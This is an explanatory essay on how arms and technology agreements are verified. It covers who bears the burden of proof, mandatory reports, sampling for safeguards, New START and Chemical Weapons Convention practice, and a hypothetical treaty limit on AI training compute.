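# Compliance proof and mandatory reporting in the verification of arms and technology agreements

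## Who has to produce the evidence that an agreement is kept

When states agree to limit a weapon or a technology, each needs to know whether the others are complying. Verification means collecting and judging evidence about this, and the verifier is whoever does the judging, whether another state, an international body or an appointed auditor. Agreements differ considerably in who has to produce the evidence. In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and got stuck on this point. The Soviet Union offered to let foreign inspectors visit suspicious sites on its territory three times a year, but the United States wanted seven visits.

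### Three inspections or seven

The inspections were meant for cases where the seismic instruments of the time could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the scientists on both sides in 1958 accepted only one criterion for distinguishing them. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. When the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement and the event stays unidentified. Inspectors would then go to the site to find out whether someone had set off a bomb.

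Nobody knew how many unexplained events there would be each year. At the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts, where Western and Soviet scientists worked out a monitoring network, estimates for events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting a share of the unidentified events, probably 30 percent. It expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year on Soviet soil.

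The United States then lowered the number of inspections it asked for. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) spoke of eight to ten and corrected Khrushchev's impression that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four. By April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had come down to seven in a joint letter, preserved in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The letter also shows a disagreement over what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the quota and expected the rest to follow easily, but the Western governments would not agree to a quota before they knew how an inspection would work. Their position seems fair, because seven visits on which the host decides what the inspectors see could be worth less than three on which they look around freely.

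Mark Daley returns to this episode in *Proving the Negative* (2026), a War on the Rocks article about AI agreements. Daley argues that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The original twenty was based on a sampling rule, but the later cuts look much more like bargaining. The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified US documents, reports that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on the arrangements.

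Moscow feared spying. In July 1962 the American ambassador cabled that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that summer's talks. Kennedy offered any reasonable security measure on the inspectors' journey, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could examine a limited area around it. But on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had previously accepted. His reason, which the American envoy, Harriman, recorded in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, was that American assurances reminded him of a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that the cat would have the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

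He had some grounds for this. According to the National Security Archive, American officials valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", in Eisenhower's phrase. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Escorts and sealed routes could not have removed that worry completely, because an inspector who followed every rule might still have discovered the weakness.

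The three governments banned the tests they could monitor from a distance. Their treaty, signed on 5 August 1963 and reproduced in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. Underground tests remained legal if their debris stayed within those borders. The treaty has no inspection clause. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

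Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the level Washington wanted in 1963, and that the 100 to 500 ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and China turned out to be about zero. Much of the quarrel concerned an uncertainty that better instruments soon removed. Neither side could know this at the time, and they had to decide who would bear that uncertainty until then.

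Soviet and Western delegates argued about who had to produce the evidence in a technical working group in late 1959. The Soviet delegates wanted to allow an inspection only when an event showed positive signs of being an explosion. The Western delegates replied that no such signs existed and made counterproposals that, in the Soviet view, would have left most recorded events open to suspicion. An unexplained tremor counted as an earthquake under the Soviet rule until somebody showed otherwise, while the Western rule continued to treat it as a possible explosion.

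### Three ways to divide the work

An agreement can leave the verifier to gather the evidence itself through national technical means, a state's own remote instruments for watching others, such as satellites, radar and seismic sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the earliest US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied on them alone. The watched party gives up very little, since it lets no one in and its main duty is not to interfere with the monitoring. Later treaties forbid jamming satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets. The verifier pays for the instruments and has to know where to look and what a violation looks like from far away.

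When remote instruments are not enough, the verifier has to inspect in person. An on-site inspection is a visit by the verifier to a place under the inspected party's control. A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that the verifier demands because of a suspicion, and it may take place somewhere the party never declared. The inspections that Moscow and Washington negotiated over were close to this kind, because inspectors would have gone where seismograph readings pointed rather than to sites on an agreed list. Such access exposes the inspected party's secrets, as Khrushchev saw. It can also be expensive, or at least appear so. In 1960 a study for the Pentagon estimated that 21 seismic control posts in the Soviet Union would cost 1 to 5 billion dollars, including airfields and icebreakers. Officials rejected the estimate as inflated a few weeks later.

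Alternatively, the party must file a statement of specified facts, called a mandatory report or declaration, and the verifier checks it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the declarations with what they find. Several US–Russian treaties require similar exchanges of data on missiles. The party is responsible for supplying the information because it already knows what it owns or can make its facility operators keep accounts. The verifier can then start from a list instead of searching a whole country. In return, the party discloses where things are and opens the listed places to regular visits.

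Most of what inspectors do on these visits is simple, such as counting, measuring, and tipping cans of nuclear material to feel the weight. Some checks require far more. At a total of three missile assembly plants in each other's territories, the United States and the Soviet Union posted 30 monitors to live nearby and watch everything leaving the plants that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Checking a party's list also does not reveal what the party left off it. Dorn and Scott (2000) recount in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* that Iraq was able to acquire and store some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium while under IAEA inspection, because the agency did not search undeclared sites.

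The remaining possibility is to require a compliance proof, which here means evidence that a party must produce to show that it has met an obligation, where failure to produce it counts against the party. The term has no settled definition in the literature. Baker's catalogue of nuclear verification methods, for example, has a heading for mandatory self-reporting but none for compliance proofs. The evidence could be a shipping record, an object laid out for examination, or the output of a tamper-resistant device, and it need not be a proof in the mathematical sense. Some missile treaties come close to requiring such proof when they make a party open the roof of a building so that satellites can see what is inside.

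If the test-ban negotiators had agreed on a duty to demonstrate compliance, the Soviet Union would have had to produce evidence of an earthquake after each unexplained tremor, perhaps by sharing recordings from its nearest stations or giving access to the site. If it produced nothing, the tremor would have remained a suspected test. The Soviet Union would have carried most of the burden and would have chosen, within limits, what to reveal. The verifier would have needed less access to Soviet territory, and less knowledge of it, than under a challenge inspection.

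But it would have needed some way to rule out forgery, a problem the negotiators had already met. In 1958 Western experts objected to seismic stations under Soviet control because somebody could swap a few wires and make an explosion register as an earthquake. When the two governments later discussed unmanned stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil, Kennedy asked that American or international observers visit them occasionally with their own portable seismometers and compare the readings. This was again a demand for access, though a smaller one. There is also a risk that an honest party will have no convincing way to show it has done nothing wrong.

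Mandatory reporting and compliance proof differ in who has to produce the evidence. If a party reports, "We trained no model above the limit," a verifier who doubts it has to find the evidence. Under a duty of proof, the verifier gives the same statement no weight until the party supplies evidence for it.

Working regimes mix these methods. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states file declarations, inspectors check them, and national intelligence agencies pass on tips about secret sites. In states with an Additional Protocol, a stronger type of agreement, inspectors can go to nearly any location. The main US–Russian treaties combined data exchanges with satellites and inspections. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of either type, which is encouraging, but he also counts only a few known attempts at serious violation, so these systems have had few hard tests.

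### Voluntary openness and enforcement

Governments also publish information about their forces to calm a rival. This voluntary confidence-building differs from both duties because the government chooses what to reveal and can stop at any time without breaking an agreement. In March 1960 the Soviet Union fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and the Americans heard that the seismic waves matched those of a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. The match suggested that Soviet tests would be easier to detect than Washington thought. Albert Latter, an American physicist in the talks, refused to believe the claim, since the Russians "have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales judge that the Soviet figure was about right. But no rule required Moscow to supply the details or set out how Washington should interpret their absence.

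A United Nations overview divides verification into monitoring, technical analysis and a judgement on whether the party complies. Enforcement, meaning what the other parties do about a violation, comes afterwards. Dorn and Scott, who survey the incentives and penalties in disarmament treaties, give an example from the mid-1980s, when the UN Secretary-General verified that Iraq was using chemical weapons in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but the finding did not make Iraq stop. Similarly, a missing compliance proof changes what the verifier may conclude about a party, but it carries no penalty unless the agreement adds one.

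### A limit on AI training as the worked example

The newest candidate for such agreements is the training of AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which some duty or ban applies. Baker imagines a rule requiring an independent auditor to approve any run above a threshold in advance, and adds that the threshold should move as better algorithms get the same result from less computing. Daley's test case is a US–China agreement to declare and monitor every run above a threshold. The rest of this discussion uses a simpler example, in which two states agree that no training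 run may exceed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That figure is only an illustration.

These two states could use any of the three arrangements. Each could watch the other's data centres by satellite. The buildings and their power supply are hard to hide, but images don't show how many operations are performed inside. Each could instead file a list of its large training runs and let the other check it. Or each could be required to produce evidence that every large run stayed under the limit.

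Khrushchev's objection applies almost unchanged to computing. Daley points out that, to judge whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are working on. From the answers, it could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Baker thinks that inspection methods that protect privacy, if developed, would reduce such worries to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control. Daley is less sure. He considers it still conjecture that monitoring can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, against an adversary with the resources of a state.

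## How a mandatory report makes violations easier to detect

Baker argues that mandatory reports help a verifier even when a state that intends to break the agreement files a false one, because the state has to tell much more detailed lies and may contradict itself by accident. Both effects depend on somebody checking the report, and a verifier usually has time to check only part of it.

### Working from a list

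A verifier who has a list of missiles and their locations does not have to search a whole country. The main US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties also made each side report the dimensions of its missiles, so that an inspector with a tape measure could tell whether a missile was the type on the list.

False reports are much easier to detect when they have to be detailed. Baker gives the example of Russia's intercontinental missiles. If Russia reported only a national total, the verifier would need to know about many bases before it could show that the total was false. If Russia reported the number at each base, inspecting one base could be enough. Suppose a country has ten bases with 33 missiles each and wants to conceal 30 of its 330 missiles, so it declares a total of 300. An inspector who counts 33 at one base has not disproved that total, because the other nine bases could hold 267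 between them. But if the country has declared 30 at each base, the same count proves the declaration false.

The country could instead put all 30 surplus missiles at one base and report the other nine bases truthfully. It would then have to hope that nobody inspected that base, or move the missiles out before the inspectors came. Short notice of an inspection makes moving them harder. In some inspections under START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991 on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could also patrol the edge of the site, stand at the exits and examine departing vehicles.

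A duty to report also makes a chance discovery more useful. Suppose a treaty allows 700 missiles and a satellite photographs one in a forest. The photograph alone is nearly useless, because the missile may be one of the 700. But if the owner has to list the location of every missile and the forest isn't on the list, inspectors can identify the missile as a violation without counting the others.

Baker makes a similar point about nuclear sites. States with an Additional Protocol must declare sites such as workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If the IAEA learns of an undeclared workshop in one of these states, it has strong grounds to suspect a secret programme, because states generally have no peaceful reason to leave one out of the declaration. The same workshop would look less suspicious in a state that never had to declare it.

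For missiles, this reasoning works only while the list is up to date. Some missiles are mobile so that an enemy cannot find them, and START I let either side suspend nearly the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Neither government would accept a limit on how often or for how long it could do this, though both agreed that it should be rare.

### When statements do not match

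A government that lies in one statement has to keep its other statements and its paperwork consistent with the lie. Syria failed to do this with barite, a heavy mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. Its atomic energy authority bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006. Israel later bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA eventually judged to have been "very likely" an undeclared nuclear reactor. Syria told the agency that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but supplied no evidence for this. The shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Neither explanation accounts for why the Syrian authority stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

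The mismatch showed that at least one of the two explanations was wrong, but it did not prove that Syria had built a reactor, because hospitals and acid filters are both innocent uses. Syria was also responding to an investigation rather than filing a routine declaration, and the investigation began only after the bombing, when Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the site.

North Korea's 1992 declaration is better evidence for routine reporting. North Korea had accepted IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections, and so had to declare its plutonium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state must separate it from the fuel before using it in a bomb. When the IAEA compared the declaration with its own samples, it found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it claimed. The inspectors could establish this without finding the missing plutonium.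 Baker treats the case as an exception because the safeguards of the time seldom revealed activities beyond those they were designed to check. The diplomacy that followed did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

A state can avoid contradicting itself by refusing to answer, as both Syria and Iran did with some of the agency's questions. Baker takes this as a sign that credible cover stories are hard to invent. When Iran did answer a question about one suspected site, it said there had been no activity there during a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this claim. A refusal to submit a periodic report is also easy to notice, because the verifier knows when the report is due.

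Honest parties produce mismatches too, because scales and laboratory analyses have errors and clerks write down wrong numbers. When the IAEA finds a significant discrepancy, it therefore first asks the state for an explanation. It may repeat the measurements, sometimes while the operator shuts down a process line for a recount. This takes time, which a cheat can use to prepare an excuse. But if an agency treated every clerical error as a violation, governments would soon ignore its warnings.

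### How many entries to check

A verifier that picks declared items at random can calculate how many it needs to check. A safeguards manual from the IAEA (1982) gives the formula and its derivation. Let N be the number of declared items, d the number that the party has falsified and n the number that the verifier checks. If a check always exposes a falsified item, the verifier fails only if it checks none of the falsified items, because finding one is enough to show that the declaration is false.

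The chance that a random sample leaves out one particular item is 1 − n/N. If the verifier checks 50 items out of 200, for instance, each item has a 75 percent chance of escaping. The chance that all d falsified items escape is roughly this figure multiplied by itself d times:

(1 − n/N)^d

The verifier must decide what chance of missing them all it is willing to accept. This accepted chance is β. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

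n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

which the verifier rounds up to the next whole number.

Suppose a list has 200 entries and the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of missing every false one, so β = 0.05. If the party has falsified ten entries, the verifier needs 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 52 checks. If it has falsified only one, the verifier needs 200 × 0.95 = 190 checks. That would be a problem for the two states with a limit of 10^26 FLOP on AI training, because a single run above the limit could be a serious violation, and they would have to check 95 percent of the declared runs to detect it this reliably.

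The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed. If one falsified item escapes, the same number of checks is spread over one fewer item, so the next falsified item is slightly more likely to be caught. For ten false entries out of 200, the exact answer is 51 checks instead of 52. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method never saves more than three checks in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

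Long lists require only slightly more checks than short ones. If 5 percent of the entries are false, a list of 200 requires 52 checks, while lists of 2,000 and 20,000 each require 60. The number of checks depends mostly on what share of the list the party must falsify to gain anything from cheating.

For nuclear material, the agency works this out from how much missing material would matter. One of the manual's examples is a store of 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. The agency wants to notice if 8 kg is missing, its estimate of what one bomb requires. A cheat who empties whole containers would have to empty about 21 to get that much, and the formula gives 48 checks.

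Baker notes that critics consider the agency's estimates too high by a factor of between two and eight. If 4 kg were enough for a bomb, inspectors would need 89 checks, and if 1 kg were enough, they would need 243 of the 360. The statistics are reliable here, but the number of checks depends heavily on the disputed estimate of how much material a bomb needs.

A cheat could also take a little from many containers. In another example, a plant has 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and the agency wants to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A cheat who empties containers must empty 75, so inspectors make 470 quick, rough measurements. If the rough instrument misses any loss below a fifth of the contents, the cheat can take up to 4 kg from each container unnoticed, but then needs 375 containers. With so many false entries, 96 checks with a more precise instrument are enough. This is why inspectors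 use a quick, rough method on many items and a precise one on few.

Spreading the theft over several parts of the plant doesn't help the cheat either. In the manual's example, somebody takes 400 kg from one part, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third. The chances of missing the theft in each part are 45, 14 and 81 percent. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of just under 5 percent of missing the theft entirely, as planned.

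These results hold only if the party cannot change its report after learning which items the verifier will check. At some facilities, the IAEA addresses this by requiring the operator to declare certain materials when they arrive and then hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may come at short notice. The operator therefore has to commit to a figure before it knows whether inspectors will come.

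The formula covers only declared items. N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of false entries among them, and the verifier draws its sample from the same list. If a state hides 30 missiles in a tunnel and declares none of them, the verifier cannot find them by sampling the list, even if it checks all 200 declared missiles.

### What the missile treaties required

Washington and Moscow put much of this into practice in three treaties. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. START I limited long-range nuclear weapons until 2009, and New START, signed in 2010, replaced it. The treaties required each side to tell the other where its restricted missiles and bombers were and when it destroyed any. Baker notes that inspectors visited only declared sites under all three treaties, and that the two sides used satellites and other means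 to search for secret ones.

Regular reports give the verifier a series of figures to compare with one another and with its own observations, so a false figure can conflict with declarations or observations made long after it was filed. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and the two countries exchanged updated figures twice a year. In one exchange before the limits took effect in February 2018, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States declared 1,585 deployed warheads, down from 1,688 six months earlier, and Russia declared 1,512, up from 1,400.

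Notifications filled the gaps between updates. A party had to report, for example, when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country, according to the Arms Control Association. The two countries exchanged more than 1,000 notifications in the first six months. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* puts the total since February 2011 at 19,852, which works out at about six a day.

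Some of the treaties also used serial numbers to track individual missiles. Without them, a party could swap one missile for another, or move one missile between two bases so that inspectors counted it twice. If inspectors can compare the number on the missile with the number on the list, a replacement needs a convincingly forged number.

START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher, so counting launchers gave an upper limit but not necessarily the real number. New START instead limited the warheads actually deployed. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the parties exchanged lists of the warheads on individual missiles, and that an inspection team could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, provided that the inspectors could still see how many there were.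 This applied the per-base principle to a single missile and disclosed very little beyond the number of warheads.

Quotas in the three treaties ranged from 10 to 28 inspections. New START allowed each side 18 a year. The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both countries used all 18 in the first year and that the visits let each side confirm the declared data. By the time of the Federation's count, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections between them, close to the maximum.

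Eighteen visits a year is a small number for an arsenal of this size, but it seems adequate for detecting the cheating that would have mattered. Russia declared 498 deployed missiles and bombers in the exchange described above. Suppose, generously, that every American visit had checked the warheads on one of them. If Russia had overloaded 50, the chance of catching at least one within a year would have been about 85 percent. If it had overloaded five, the chance would have been about 17 percent in one year and around 60 percent over five years if the extra warheads stayed in place. Five overloaded missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of some 1,500 deployed warheads each.

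The treaties on long-range weapons also required the parties to share telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. These data help the other side work out how many warheads a new type of missile can carry. A party could fabricate the data it shared, but the other side could also record the transmissions with its own instruments and compare them with the report. To keep this independent record available, START I banned encrypting the signal, jamming foreign receivers, sending the data in a narrow beam or storing them in a capsule that falls to the ground, with a few exceptions each year.

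New START required much less. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes an annual exchange of telemetry covering up to five launches. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty did not need telemetry to confirm compliance, since inspectors now counted warheads directly. By Baker's account, telemetry stayed in the treaty because some senators associated it with the success of START I. Even an accurate, detailed report can add little if it doesn't bear on anything the agreement limits.

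### What the reports caught

The three treaties produced one allegation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Development had begun about five years before the accusation. Baker tentatively judges the American monitoring adequate because the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing, and gives most of the credit to remote instruments. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States left the treaty over the dispute.

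Mandatory reports could not have made violations of the INF Treaty much easier to detect, because the treaty was a total ban. Once the two sides had destroyed the more than 2,600 missiles it prohibited, a truthful list of deployed missiles would have been empty, so there would have been no entries to sample.

The other known disputes were smaller. In 2001, Russia questioned whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one missile type under START I. The State Department confirmed Russian compliance with New START every year until the later breakdown. Neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. The reporting rules may have deterred them, or they may never have wanted to, and we can't tell which from the record.

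### After Russia stopped reporting

The COVID-19 pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020. The total was still 328 in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, published after the two governments extended the treaty in 2021. The State Department (2025) says that Russia has failed to allow American inspections since 2022. For a while after the inspections stopped, the United States still received Russian lists but could not check them on site.

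Russia then suspended the treaty, effective 28 February 2023, which Washington considers legally invalid. A State Department statement in Inside Defense's *Key Issues Budget 'parity' Summer CUAS demo EW in Ukraine* confirms that Russia did not deliver the update due in March. Russia also stopped sending the required notifications and telemetry data. The missing update was obvious at once, but it did not show whether Russia had stayed within the limits.

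Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) says both countries had to rely largely on their own intelligence after the inspections were disrupted. Satellites are a reasonable substitute for inspections when counting missile silos, bombers and submarines, but a poor one when counting warheads, which sit out of sight at the tip of the missile. Both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do, so either side could raise its warhead count, the figure hardest to obtain from a distance, without building a new missile.

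New START expired in February 2026, ending both its limits and the legal duty to report. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. In August, when the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a time, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. Keeping the limits would not by itself have brought back the lists or the inspections.

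The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced no arms control agreement, although the White House said the three countries would hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks. China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and China still wants them to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for communication in a crisis. Neither would require any of the three countries to declare where its missiles are or how many warheads they carry.

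## Requiring a party to prove its own compliance

If New START had required each side to prove twice a year that it was within the treaty's limits, Russia's missing update of March 2023 would have counted against it in judging whether it was within those limits. The negotiators would still have had to decide how much a missing update should count.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to put evidence forward, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the judge is still in doubt after hearing everything. A treaty can impose either on a state without the other. It could make a state open its records to inspectors but leave the accuser to prove a violation, or it could let inspectors gather all the evidence but count any remaining doubt against the state. The 1959 quarrel over unexplained tremors was about the burden of persuasion,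 since both sides assumed that inspectors would collect the evidence.

### The duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, explicitly requires its members to produce evidence of their compliance. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The inspected state then has the right and the obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". Calling this a right as well makes sense because a wrongly accused state will want inspectors to see any evidence that clears it.

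Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. No later than 12 hours after they land, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, for example with traffic logs or video, and it must give the inspectors these records when they reach the perimeter. It must let them inside within 108 hours of landing. A state that is violating the convention could use those four and a half days to remove or hide evidence, and the exit records are only a partial remedy because the state may keep them itself. Inspectors at the perimeter may check departing vehicles, but not people or private passenger cars.

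Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they may see. The state can cover equipment, switch off computers, limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, or restrict inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A state that gives less than full access must also try to offer another way to resolve the concern. It may protect national security, but it may not use this as an excuse to conceal a violation.

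These rules do not assign the burden of persuasion. The inspectors report the facts and assess how much access and cooperation they received. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, then considers whether a violation has occurred. It could treat a refusal to lift a cover as evidence of guilt, but no rule requires it to. Governments have not agreed that the decision belongs to the Council. Dorn and Scott report that during the negotiations the United States opposed putting compliance to a vote, and afterwards maintained that each state decides for itself. Governments could therefore draw different conclusions from the same missing evidence.

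### How the clause has fared

Nobody has tested this duty in a real challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested one since 1997. The organisation has instead sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries. The practical arrangements were also incomplete, as 51 of the 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors.

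*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018, after the chemical attack at Douma, instead of launching air strikes. But an accuser takes a risk, because the Council can vote by a three-quarters majority to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, and can later consider making an accuser who abused the right pay some of the cost.

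Members have used a milder procedure, in which a state asks the Council to obtain clarification from another state, which must reply within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain made such a request on 5 March 2026, and Russia responded on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the Council again in May. A state can meet the deadline with an unconvincing answer. The accuser can then ask for more information, and after that for a special session, but again no rule specifies what the Council should conclude from a poor answer.

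The dispute over Sudan shows what happens when nobody has settled who bears the burden of proof. The United States determined in 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons the year before, which Sudan denies. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that Washington called in July for a full declaration and unrestricted access for inspectors, and refused to accept Sudan's own investigation as a substitute. By November, other OPCW members had asked for clarification. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director general, Sabrina Dallafior, then told members it was "disappointing" that nobody had given her staff detailed information.

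Sudan's state news agency took this to mean that the accusers had no evidence. SUNA's *OIAC* (2026) adds that Sudan had offered to let experts investigate on its territory and that the Americans never responded. Dallafior did urge members to share their information, confidentially if necessary, so the agency may be right that she was criticising the accusers. But neither an accuser's failure to share intelligence nor Sudan's unfinished investigation shows whether Sudan is guilty. Under a true duty of proof, the members would have agreed beforehand on what Sudan had to produce, by when, and what they would conclude if it didn't.

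### Destroying and exhibiting weapons

The US–Soviet missile treaties were far more specific about what a party had to show. Under the INF Treaty, each side burned, blew up, crushed or cut up its banned missiles at agreed sites, and the other side could send inspectors to watch. START I required a party destroying a heavy bomber to cut off the tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two. The cuts through the tail and fuselage could not follow the factory joints, since mechanics might otherwise reassemble the aircraft. The United States cut up B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for about three months so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

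This evidence is hard to fake, because a convincing fake would have to look exactly like a bomber cut into pieces. It also reveals little, since the other side already knew what a B-52 looked like from outside. But it proves only that the owner destroyed that particular object. The INF Treaty allowed the owner to remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile, so the inspectors saw the missile destroyed but not the warhead.

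The parties exhibited weapons that remained in service. START I required each side to display its types of missile so that inspectors could check their declared dimensions, and its bombers so that inspectors could learn to tell which ones carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union could keep a long-range mobile missile, the SS-25, but it could have hidden banned SS-20s at the same bases. Up to six times a year, the United States could therefore name a base, and the Soviet Union had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, where satellites could see them.

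Disputes arose when a party changed a weapon instead of destroying it. To meet the limits of New START, the United States altered some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. In February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry complained that it could not confirm this for 56 launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States considered the alterations sufficient. Both governments had inspected the same hardware, but they disagreed about whether the work could be reversed. When a party must prove its compliance, the parties need to agree on a standard of proof as well as a procedure, because it is much harder to show that a weapon can no longer be used for a nuclear role than to show that it has been cut into five pieces.

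### When a missing proof is informative

A party that produces no evidence of its compliance has probably violated the agreement if four conditions hold: it knows what it has done, it can produce evidence of this more easily than others could find it, the evidence is hard to fake, and a compliant party would produce it.

Two 1981 papers by American economists, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, make a version of this argument for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Suppose ten sellers have goods worth $1, $2, and so on up to $10, and each can prove the value of its goods at no cost. If none of them does, buyers will pay the average, $5.50, so sellers whose goods are worth $6 or more do better by proving it. The remaining goods are worth $3 on average, so buyers now offer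 $3 to a seller who proves nothing, and the sellers with goods worth $4 and $5 then prove their value too. The offer keeps falling until every seller except the one with the worst goods has given proof. Buyers can therefore infer that a seller who proves nothing has the worst goods.

The result depends on its assumptions. If proof costs each seller 2 dollars, the process stops halfway, with the five sellers of the best goods providing proof and the other five staying silent. A buyer who sees no proof then knows only that the value is between 1 and 5. A state faces a similar obstacle, because proving compliance often means revealing a military or commercial secret.

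States usually know more about their own conduct than outsiders do, but they don't always know what they have done. In August 2007, the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country without realising that they carried warheads, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about a day and a half. Governments know even less about what private companies do. If the verifier cannot tell whether a party has the evidence, a guilty party can pretend that it has none. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring parties to keep certain records from the start, so that losing them is itself a breach.

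The premise about cost is sound for a single suspicion, because a state can post a guard at its own gate far more cheaply than a foreign intelligence agency can watch the gate from orbit. But if every party must prove its compliance all the time, the honest majority pays too, whereas an investigator spends money only on suspects. This favours asking for proof when something looks wrong, as with the opened roofs, unless routine proof is cheap enough that nobody minds giving it.

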